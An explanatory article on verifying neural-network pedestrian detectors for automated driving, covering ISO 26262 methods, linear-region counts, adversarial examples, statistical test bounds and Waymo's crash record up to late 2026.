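# Verifying a neural perception model: testing, semi-formal methods and inspection through proxies

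## Perception networks and three ways of checking them

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the scene, such as labelled boxes around people and vehicles. Driver assistance systems and automated cars use these networks to detect what is on the road. Engineers train them on examples because nobody can write down complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like. This is a problem for safety engineering, whose usual ways of checking software assume a written specification and code that a person can read. Work on the problem goes back to the 1990s, when researchers tried to extract more understandable representations from neural networks (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017).

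### One image through a pedestrian detector

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car with a forward camera, a perception network that detects pedestrians, and a control function that brakes hard when a pedestrian is in the way. The paper came from the German research project KI Absicherung, which aimed to make the safety of such networks provable.

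A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels enters the network as about 6.2 million numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. The network consists of layers of units. A typical unit in the first layer takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a small patch of the image, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

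Units in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and so on through dozens of layers. The values of all the units during one pass make up the network's internal state. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs agree well with the labels people have drawn on the training images. A state-of-the-art network may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), which reports a review of the field and workshops with Swedish automotive experts.

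The last layers produce candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a score between 0 and 1. A final step discards the boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the image shows a woman in a dark coat, half hidden by a parked van. The braking function receives a pedestrian if her box scores 0.62, but if it scores 0.41, the final step discards the box and the car does not brake for her.

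Whether an output counts as an error depends on a further convention. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis that also reprints the 2020 paper, defines a false negative (a missed pedestrian) as a real person whom no predicted box overlaps sufficiently, and a false positive (a false alarm) as a predicted box without sufficient overlap with any real object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

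$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 120 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 4,800 of the 7,200 square pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. If the required overlap is 0.5, the pedestrian counts as found. If the predicted box is 20 pixels to the right instead, the overlap falls to 3,600/8,400, or 0.43, and the prediction counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap and score that the testers required.

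If the model misses a pedestrian, the car can hit them, while a false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. Lowering the score threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### Requirements, verification and the safety case

A requirement specifies what the system must do, such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres who is at least half visible. It applies within an operating domain, the range of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the system is meant to work. Verification checks whether the model meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. If the requirement covers only people on foot, a detector can pass verification and still miss everyone in a wheelchair, a gap that validation is meant to find. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues concede that verification and validation are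 hard to tell apart in practice for perception networks. There is no complete list of relevant situations for either, because rare scenes keep occurring on the open road and conditions there change over time.

The results feed into a safety case. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview given at the car supplier Continental, uses Bishop and Bloomfield's 1998 definition: a written collection of evidence, connected by a sound and persuasive argument, which shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Because the definition includes the environment, a safety case for a detector in Bavarian towns does not automatically apply to Swedish country roads in winter.

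### What ISO 26262 lists for ordinary software

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It first appeared in 2011, and the second edition followed in 2018. In July 2024, ISO marked the vocabulary part, ISO (2018), for revision. Engineers who follow the standard assign each hazard a risk class from A (lowest) to D (highest), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The class determines how strongly the standard recommends each method.

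In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through the 2011 edition's software requirements one by one. The standard lists eight methods for verifying a software unit, the smallest separately developed piece of a program. The right-hand column follows their assessment of each method.

| Method | With ordinary code | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|
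| Walk-through | The programmer leads colleagues through the code | Needs a model that people can interpret |
| Inspection | Reviewers examine the code by a fixed procedure | Needs a model that people can interpret |
| Semi-formal verification | Formal techniques combined with others, such as testing | Possible, for example as an efficient search for inputs that give a wrong output |
| Formal verification | Proof that the code meets its specification | Needs a proof that at least a partial specification follows from the model |
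| Control flow analysis | Tracing the order in which statements run | Specific to code, though a decision tree has a comparable structure |
| Data flow analysis | Tracing how values pass between variables | Specific to code, though a network has a comparable structure |
| Static code analysis | Checking properties without running the program | Possible as a check of the model's properties, for example with a solver |
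| Semantic code analysis | Translating the code into an equivalent form that tools can analyse | Possible, and requires no interpretable model |

That edition covers testing in separate tables. Most of these methods still work for neural networks, because a tester needs only inputs and outputs. Even fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors, has a counterpart in randomly changing a network's weights.

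Salay and Czarnecki also quantified the loss. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated the share of the total weight that remains applicable, averaged over the four risk classes. With a full specification but an uninterpretable model, 26% of verification and 97% of testing remain. With an interpretable model but no specification, the shares are 50% and 52%. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor an interpretable model. Losing a second precondition can only rule out more methods, so at most about a quarter of verification and half of testing would remain, unless engineers can supply at least a partial specification. These figures are rough, since they rest on a yes-or-no judgement for each method, but they explain why engineers rely so heavily on testing in practice.

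Reviewers can't read a network's weights as they read code. In a conventional braking program, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, trace it to a requirement and judge whether the comparison is right. The corresponding item in the detector is a weight, a number such as 0.0173 that scales the output one unit passes to another. No requirement refers to it, and its effect depends on many other numbers. Salay and colleagues also point out that training on a slightly different set of images can rearrange the inside of a network arbitrarily, even where its behaviour stays similar. Even a reviewer who understood one version would have to start again with the next.

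The missing specification is a separate problem that better tools for reading networks would not solve. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Some partial rules exist. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a bounding box that implies a greater height is a false alarm. The training set cannot serve as the specification because it contains finitely many images, whereas a specification also defines what should happen for inputs that nobody has collected. Training does not verify the model either, because the algorithm fits the model to those same images.

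### Testing, formal methods and inspection via a proxy

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues took up this analysis and asked which of the standard's verification activities apply to networks, at least in principle. They list walk-through or inspection, testing grouped with semi-formal verification, and formal verification. Schwalbe later grouped the methods slightly differently. The 2023 overview uses the headings testing, "(semi-)formal" and "inspect via proxy", and the 2022 thesis also puts formal and semi-formal verification together. The later grouping is more useful because it sorts methods by what their conclusions are based on.

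In testing, engineers run the detector on labelled images, count the missed pedestrians and false alarms, and infer how it will behave on other images. This inference depends on assumptions about the function being tested that hold for much ordinary software but often fail for neural networks.

Formal and semi-formal methods analyse the network as a mathematical function. Starting from the image of the woman beside the van, an engineer can define the set of all images that differ from it by at most two brightness steps out of 255 in any pixel, and have a solver determine whether the network still draws a box around her in all of them. Schwalbe lists three things such methods are used to find: a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property being checked; the validity range, which is the region around an input where the behaviour stays the same; and the reachable set, which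 is every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

In an inspection, a person examines how an algorithm works and judges whether it makes sense. A person cannot do this by reading a neural network's weights, so Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues argue that inspection and walk-through by definition require an interpretable approximation of the model. The reviewer examines this proxy instead of the network. It may be a heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that contributed most to an output, or a set of rules that imitates the network's decisions. In 2020 the group considered heatmaps standard but not very expressive, and found few rule-extraction methods that could handle networks of the size then in use.

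Unlike the other methods, a proxy could let a reviewer recognise bad logic without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a person walking through a pedestrian classifier could do this because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. But the reviewer is judging the proxy, so the verdict applies to the network only as far as the proxy is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes.

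Authors use the word "semi-formal" loosely. Salay and Czarnecki mean a mixture of formal techniques with others such as testing. VALU3S (2022), the vocabulary of a European research project on automated systems, sorts analytical methods into formal and semi-formal by their level of formality. Schwalbe's overview lists several kinds of automated test generation as formal methods. In what follows, a semi-formal method has some formally defined, checkable steps, but its conclusion still rests on samples or on an informal link to the real world. For example, a tester can count exactly how many of the network's units a set of test images has activated, but the step from a high count to a safe detector is informal. Full proof, the stronger end of the same family, removes the reliance on samples, though someone must still argue that the proved property matters on the road.

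### Three claims about the detector

A safety engineer may want evidence for quite different statements about the same network. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues derived their statements from the ways networks fail, and set a safety goal for each kind of failure.

**Few failures across the operating domain.** If $x$ is an image drawn at random from the operating domain, the probability that the detector fails on $x$ should be below some small number. A good average is not enough, because it can hide poor results in a rare but dangerous group of scenes. For example, if the training data contained little rain, the detector may perform very poorly in rain even though its overall failure rate is low. The authors therefore ask for a separate argument for each relevant attribute and combination of attributes, such as age, weather and how much of the person is hidden.

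**Stability under small changes.** A slight disturbance that leaves the content of the image intact should not change the output. In the simplest version, for an image $x$ and a permitted size of change $\varepsilon$,

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Relevant disturbances include deliberate attacks, changes to the sensor such as a shifted camera, and natural noise such as fog or dust on the lens. It is hard to know whether such a list is complete. Stability has no value by itself, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the formula.

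The network should make decisions for the right reasons, which means representing the features that matter, such as heads and legs, and combining them sensibly. A detector trained on biased data might instead learn to predict pedestrians beneath every traffic light, and could still score well in a city where people do wait at traffic lights. Salay and Czarnecki treat a test passed for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality, and propose a new requirement that engineers analyse why each test passed or failed. No simple formula expresses the claim that a network decides for the right reasons, because the claim concerns the network's internal state as well as its output.

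Testing is the most direct way to measure how often the network fails, formal methods to check its stability, and inspection to find the reasons for its outputs, but the methods overlap. Tests on images with added fog also provide evidence about stability. Images of traffic lights with nobody beneath them can expose the faulty reasoning without anyone looking inside the network, if someone has thought to collect them.

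## Why the internal state of a network is hard to cover and to read

A perception network's internal state consists of tens of millions of numbers. They can combine in far more ways than any set of tests could cover, and few of the numbers represent anything people have a name for.

### Counting the values in one detector

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lists the layers of a well-known object detector, so readers can count the values it computes. Most of the layers belong to the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image before further layers predict boxes. The backbone's layers are convolutional, meaning that each consists of filters. A filter is a single set of weights that the network applies at many positions across the image, producing one value at each. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the first layer applies 32 filters at every pixel and produces about 2.1 million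 values. The backbone's last layer has 1,024 filters but applies them at only 8 by 8 positions, so it produces 65,536 values.

The backbone's convolutional layers have 17,856 filters in total and produce 12,386,304 values, or 189 for every pixel of the image. At 608 by 608 pixels, a size for which Redmon and Farhadi report detection results, they produce about 70 million values. ResNet-50, another common backbone, has a similar order of magnitude. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), a paper on running networks without revealing the input, counts 9,006,592 units in it.

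The number of units in a network depends on how they are counted. YOLOv3's backbone has 70 million units at the larger image size if each filter counts once at every position, but fewer than 18,000 if each filter counts only once overall. Readers need to know which method the testers used to interpret a figure for neuron coverage, the share of units that a set of tests has switched on.

### On/off patterns and linear regions

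Internal states have no natural count because the values vary continuously. For networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which compute the $\max(0,\cdot)$ function introduced earlier, researchers simplify by recording only whether each unit is on (positive output) or off (zero output). The list of ons and offs for one input is its activation pattern. A network with $N$ units has $2^N$ conceivable patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

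*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes 45 networks that reproduce the advice of an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units.

Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, each $\max(0,\cdot)$ either passes its input through or gives zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a region of the input space, and the network applies the same formula throughout that region.

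Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and six units. Each unit can be on or off, which gives 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur. The first three units compute $\max(0,x)$, $\max(0,y)$ and $\max(0,-y)$. The second and third can never be on together, because $y$ cannot be both positive and negative, and this alone rules out 16 patterns. Two of the later units copy the second and third, which rules out many more. Wherever $y > x > 0$, the output is $-x$. The literature contains six definitions of a linear region, and even this small network has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition.

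How many regions could a larger network have? Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Folding brings distant points together, so any line that a later layer draws on the folded sheet appears many times once the sheet is opened. With $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ units each, where $n$ is at least $n_0$, suitable weights give at least

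$$\lfloor n/n_0 \rfloor^{\,n_0(L-1)} \times \left[\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{n_0}\right]$$

regions. For the shape of the aircraft networks this is about $2 \times 10^{31}$.

Such weights are very special, and training doesn't seem to find them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate that a typical network with $N$ units and $n_0$ inputs has about $N^{n_0}/n_0!$ regions when $N$ is much larger than $n_0$, however many layers it has. For the aircraft networks that gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$. To create many more regions, a single unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves in one direction, which requires very large or finely coordinated weights. In experiments that agree with the estimate, a network with 96 units and two inputs started training with about 4,608 regions, out of $8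 \times 10^{28}$ conceivable patterns. Even when Hanin and Rolnick trained it to memorise random labels, the count grew only by a small factor.

This helps with networks that have five inputs, but much less with those that process camera images, because the number of inputs is in the exponent. A colour image of 608 by 608 pixels has about 1.1 million input numbers. With 70 million units, the more exact sum behind the estimate gives a number roughly 2.5 million digits long. The result is an extrapolation, since Hanin and Rolnick expect their result to hold for convolutional networks but have not checked the details. YOLOv3 also uses leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023). Leaky ReLUs still have two linear pieces, so the idea of a pattern still applies.

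A tester cannot calculate what share of the regions the tests have reached, because the total is unknown. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no efficient algorithm can count the regions exactly, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Adding test images does little to cover the regions, either. He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* that, in a variety of trained classifiers, almost every region contained at most one training image. If detectors are similar, 10,000 test images reach roughly 10,000 regions, and the next image from the road will probably fall into an untested one.

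### One unit for many features, one feature over many units

The units of a network generally don't have individual meanings, such as "head" or "wheel", that would let a reviewer cope with a very large state. In a distributed representation, a feature such as "head" corresponds to a combination of values across many units, and each of those units also takes part in other features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units.

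Imagine a layer with only four units that has to represent six features. It can give each feature its own pair of units:

| Feature | Units switched on |
|---|---|
| Head | 1 and 2 |
| Wheel | 1 and 3 |
| Traffic light | 1 and 4 |
| Tree | 2 and 3 |
| Bag | 2 and 4 |
| Post | 3 and 4 |

The next layer can distinguish all six features as long as only one is present at a time. But a reviewer who sees that unit 1 is on knows only that the image contains a head, a wheel or a traffic light. The scheme is also ambiguous when features appear together, because a head next to a post switches on all four units, and so does a wheel next to a bag. It therefore works best for features that seldom appear together. For such features, 100 units provide 4,950 pairs, each of which can represent a different feature.

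Trained networks use graded values and less tidy combinations than this example, and engineers would have to measure how far a particular detector relies on superposition. But the example shows why tests of single features can mislead. The detector may handle every head and every post correctly and still fail on an unusual combination of the two. Schwalbe attributes the black-box character of neural networks to the combination of their size and distributed representation. This is why methods that extract features usually look for combinations of units rather than single units.

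### Adversarial examples and the validity range

The validity range of a test on one image is how far the test's result extends. Measured as a distance, it is the largest $r$ such that no change to the image smaller than $r$ alters the network's output.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, sometimes imperceptibly, so that the network gives a wrong output. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, trace their discovery to work published in 2014. Every adversarial example sets an upper limit on the validity range around the original input. If a change of size $\varepsilon$ makes the detector miss a pedestrian it had found, the range around the original image is at most $\varepsilon$.

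Simple arithmetic shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Take the woman beside the parked van, whose box scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5. Scale the image's 1.1 million input numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so that one brightness step is 1/255. Suppose that the score changes by only 0.00005 for each full unit of change in any one input, and that these slopes $w_i$ stay about the same nearby. If an attacker shifts every input by one step in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up:

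$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \approx \frac{1}{255} \times 1{,}108{,}992 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.22 .$$

The score falls to 0.40, so the final step discards the box. Shifting every input by one step in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.0002, because nearly all the effects cancel. A tester who adds random noise to thousands of images could easily miss the problem.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its linear region in small networks trained on handwritten digits. The average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Two inputs closer together than this probably lie in the same region, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that the network is then unlikely to classify them differently. This gives a rough, cautious bound on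 the validity range. The range may cover a great many regions, because the output is continuous across boundaries and only its slope changes. But the distance that linearity alone supports shrinks as networks grow.

Adversarial examples show that passing a test on one image is little evidence that the detector handles neighbouring images correctly, unless someone has checked those too. They don't show that it often fails on ordinary roads, since such well-coordinated changes hardly ever arise by chance. Schwalbe also notes that some wrong outputs persist when the altered image changes further, and that real-world contamination such as graffiti can act as an adversarial change. One possible cause of adversarial examples is that the training data contains noise patterns that people do not see but that happen to predict the right answer, so the network learns to use them.

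### Four assumptions behind ordinary testing

Schwalbe identifies four assumptions that engineers make, usually without stating them, when they test and verify conventional software. Neural networks undermine all four.

Testers assume that the function is not chaotic. If a conventional program brakes correctly for an obstacle at 20 metres, they don't expect it to fail at 20.01 metres. A neural network can break this assumption because it can be brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input can change the output abruptly. A detector might find a woman in one video frame and miss her in the next, even though only the sensor noise has changed.

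They also assume that they know what influences the output, so that they can draw conclusions about cases between two tests. Suppose the detector finds the woman at 10 metres and at 30 metres. If distance is the only thing that matters, it seems safe to conclude that it will also find her at 20 metres. But the network may also have learned to use the regular pattern of the kerbstones behind her, which the van may hide at 20 metres. This problem arises because automated modelling lets an algorithm, not a person, determine what the function depends on, and the network's black-box character hides the result.

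A further assumption is that engineers can build in what they already know. In ordinary software, a programmer who learns of a special case can add a check for it and leave the rest alone. Automated modelling does not guarantee that engineers can make such a local change. In Schwalbe's example, a network fails to associate heads with people, so it misses anyone whose head is the only visible part. Engineers can retrain it on more such images, but the network uses the same weights for other cases, so the new version may do worse on cyclists. Schwalbe calls this a lack of local adaptivity, and it means that the network needs a full new verification after every retraining.

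Engineers can still put rules outside the network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and includes a rule engine with checks such as "pedestrians do not fly". The engine only examines detections the network has already made, so it can reject a false alarm but cannot recover a missed pedestrian.

The last assumption is that someone can describe the input space well enough to judge whether the tests cover it. SMIRK's developers got close to this by limiting the operating domain to clear daytime weather on a rural single-lane road, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They could then list eight pedestrian appearances and 616 movements for each, giving 4,928 scenarios. A detector for real streets works in an open world, where a person may be carrying a mattress or wearing a carnival costume. Its inputs are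 also non-symbolic. The requirement refers to "a pedestrian", but the network receives brightness values, and most possible arrays of these values are meaningless noise.

### Too many states, unreadable states and unknown states

The word "complexity" covers several difficulties here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The number of states is probably the least important difficulty. A conventional program with ten 32-bit variables has $2^{320}$ possible states, more than the number of activation patterns in a 300-unit network, yet engineers routinely verify such programs. They can because the variables have names and the code has rules, so a condition such as "distance below stopping distance" covers an enormous number of states at once. A solver can do something similar for a network by treating all the inputs in a linear region together, though the computation can become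 extremely hard.

The internal state's lack of human meaning is a separate problem from the number of states to cover. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, each a known physical quantity, and perhaps $2 \times 10^{10}$ regions, which a computer could conceivably go through, but this does not make their units easier to interpret. Conversely, a perfect translation of internal states into human concepts would help a reviewer spot bad logic, but a tester would still face more combinations of concepts than anyone could try.

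Nobody can say which internal states real images produce, and this difficulty gets the least attention. Some evidence suggests that these states are a small fraction of the total. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) reports experiments with data on a circle placed in spaces with more and more dimensions. The number of linear regions along the circle stayed proportional to the number of units and did not rise with the number of inputs. If street scenes vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, the number with 2.5 million digits greatly overstates how many states matter. But no equation describes the set of street scenes as one describes a circle, so when engineers find a combination of units that their tests have never switched on, they cannot tell whether they have overlooked a dangerous scene or whether no real scene could produce it.

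## Testing on samples and what the failure count supports

If testers draw their test cases from real scenes, they don't need to know which internal states those scenes produce. The test will include only states that real scenes produce, and the common ones will appear more often. Testers can then estimate how often the detector fails, with a margin of error that depends mostly on the number of cases.

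### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a detector fails on a proportion $p$ of the cases in its operating domain, and a tester draws $n$ cases independently. The detector handles any one of them correctly with probability $1-p$, and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, set this to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

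The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ cases without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

If the requirement allows the pedestrian detector to miss one person in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 cases without a miss, or about 30,000, for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the number rises to about 46,000. The confidence level describes how reliably the test catches a bad detector. One that misses more than one person in 10,000 would fail the 30,000-case test at least 95% of the time. The confidence level is not the probability that this detector meets the requirement, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian methods use that knowledge and can sometimes shorten the test.

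The derivation uses only whether each case passed or failed, so 30,000 clean cases support the same bound for a network with 300 units as for one with 70 million. The bound limits the total share of road scenes on which the detector fails. It is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that 10,000 test images reach only about 10,000 of an astronomical number of linear regions. The detector can fail in regions that no test has reached without exceeding the bound, as long as real scenes rarely fall into them. Because the bound covers only the total share, a clean run doesn't identify the scenes on which the detector fails.

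The tester also has to decide what counts as a case. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that failed on one frame in 10,000 would fail about 11 times an hour. Most of those failures would be harmless because the camera records the same person again a thirtieth of a second later, so an encounter with a pedestrian is a better unit. If a car in a town has 100 encounters an hour, one miss in 10,000 means one missed pedestrian for every 100 hours of driving. That is still a lot for a fleet, which is why the numbers below are so large.

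### When the test turns up failures

With $k$ failures in $n$ cases, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
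| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 169,600 |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but detectors that exceed the requirement often fail it. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20,000 is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. A test of 63,000 cases that allows two misses raises that chance to 39%. A detector would have to be ten times as good as required to pass the shorter test about three times in four. A developer who plans for the minimum of 30,000 cases should therefore expect to need more.

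The tester must fix the number of cases and the permitted failures in advance. Extending the test after each failure until the numbers look acceptable gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. Littlewood and Wright observe that people commonly demand the removal of every known fault from safety-critical software. A failure therefore ends the test, and a new test begins once engineers have fixed the fault. Their paper addresses how long that new test should be. For ordinary software, there is at least a case for giving the old results some weight, since the programmer changed only a few lines. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the safe course is to start counting from zero.

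### Rates too low to test

Halving the permitted failure rate doubles the number of cases required. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in $10^9$ hours. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or about 342 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

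Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method avoids the problem. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, also need too much testing. They also object to assuming that redundant systems fail independently, an assumption that would greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a camera network and a lidar network each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters, and testers would need 30,000 clean cases for each network instead of 300 million for the pair. But suppose both fail only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of encounters, and each then misses one person in 100, independently of the other. Each still misses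 one in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in a million encounters, a hundred times the calculated rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers cannot meet some requirements and, more often, cannot demonstrate that they have met them. Standards only partly reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show that way.

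Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet does no worse on injuries. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths before a car goes on sale.

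*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes part of this, noting that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism matters for comparisons based on a handful of deaths. It does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and it hardly affects an estimate based on 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend exact intervals for fewer than 30 events.

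### What a robotaxi fleet has recorded

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate excludes freeways, is corrected for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

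Waymo's published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, where the human average would have produced about 58. For three events, the table above gives an upper bound of 7.75, which is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. So the small number of events is not a reason to doubt the difference. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and a system that does not change.

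Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They found 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, a result the institute considers unreliable. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Lower speeds usually mean milder crashes, whoever is driving, and more miles would not fix this problem with the comparison.

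All this is evidence about a complete driving system. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, planning software decides how the car responds, and remote staff can help when a car is stuck. The closest test of pedestrian detection in the data is the count of crashes that injured a pedestrian, which is 7 against an expected total of about 93. That count does not give the miss rate of any one network, because a camera network could miss many people whom the lidar detects, and a car that detects a pedestrian perfectly can still brake too late. The crash counts also include every collision, regardless of who was at fault.

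Waymo's freeway service in 2026 illustrates the limits of a good record. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused the service, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide.

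These incidents don't contradict the 82%, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeway closures. They also involved no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have appeared in a count of injury crashes anyway. A tester who counts only injuries will record a success when a car drives among road workers without touching anyone, even though the car has failed by any sensible requirement.

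There is also disagreement about whether to treat the 271.3 million miles as one system's record. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, that recent miles dominate the total, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It evaluates each new release by separate methods before using it. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on injuries so far. For a claim about the current release, only its own miles count directly, and older miles help only as far as the earlier releases resemble it. If the current release drove 20 million miles without a death, that would support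 an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

### Neighbouring frames

Most perception testing uses recorded, labelled images, which make it easy to break the assumptions behind the bound without noticing. The simplest assumption is that the cases are independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video, which might show a few dozen people, each in hundreds of nearly identical frames. If the detector finds a woman in one frame, it will probably find her in the next, so the second success adds little evidence.

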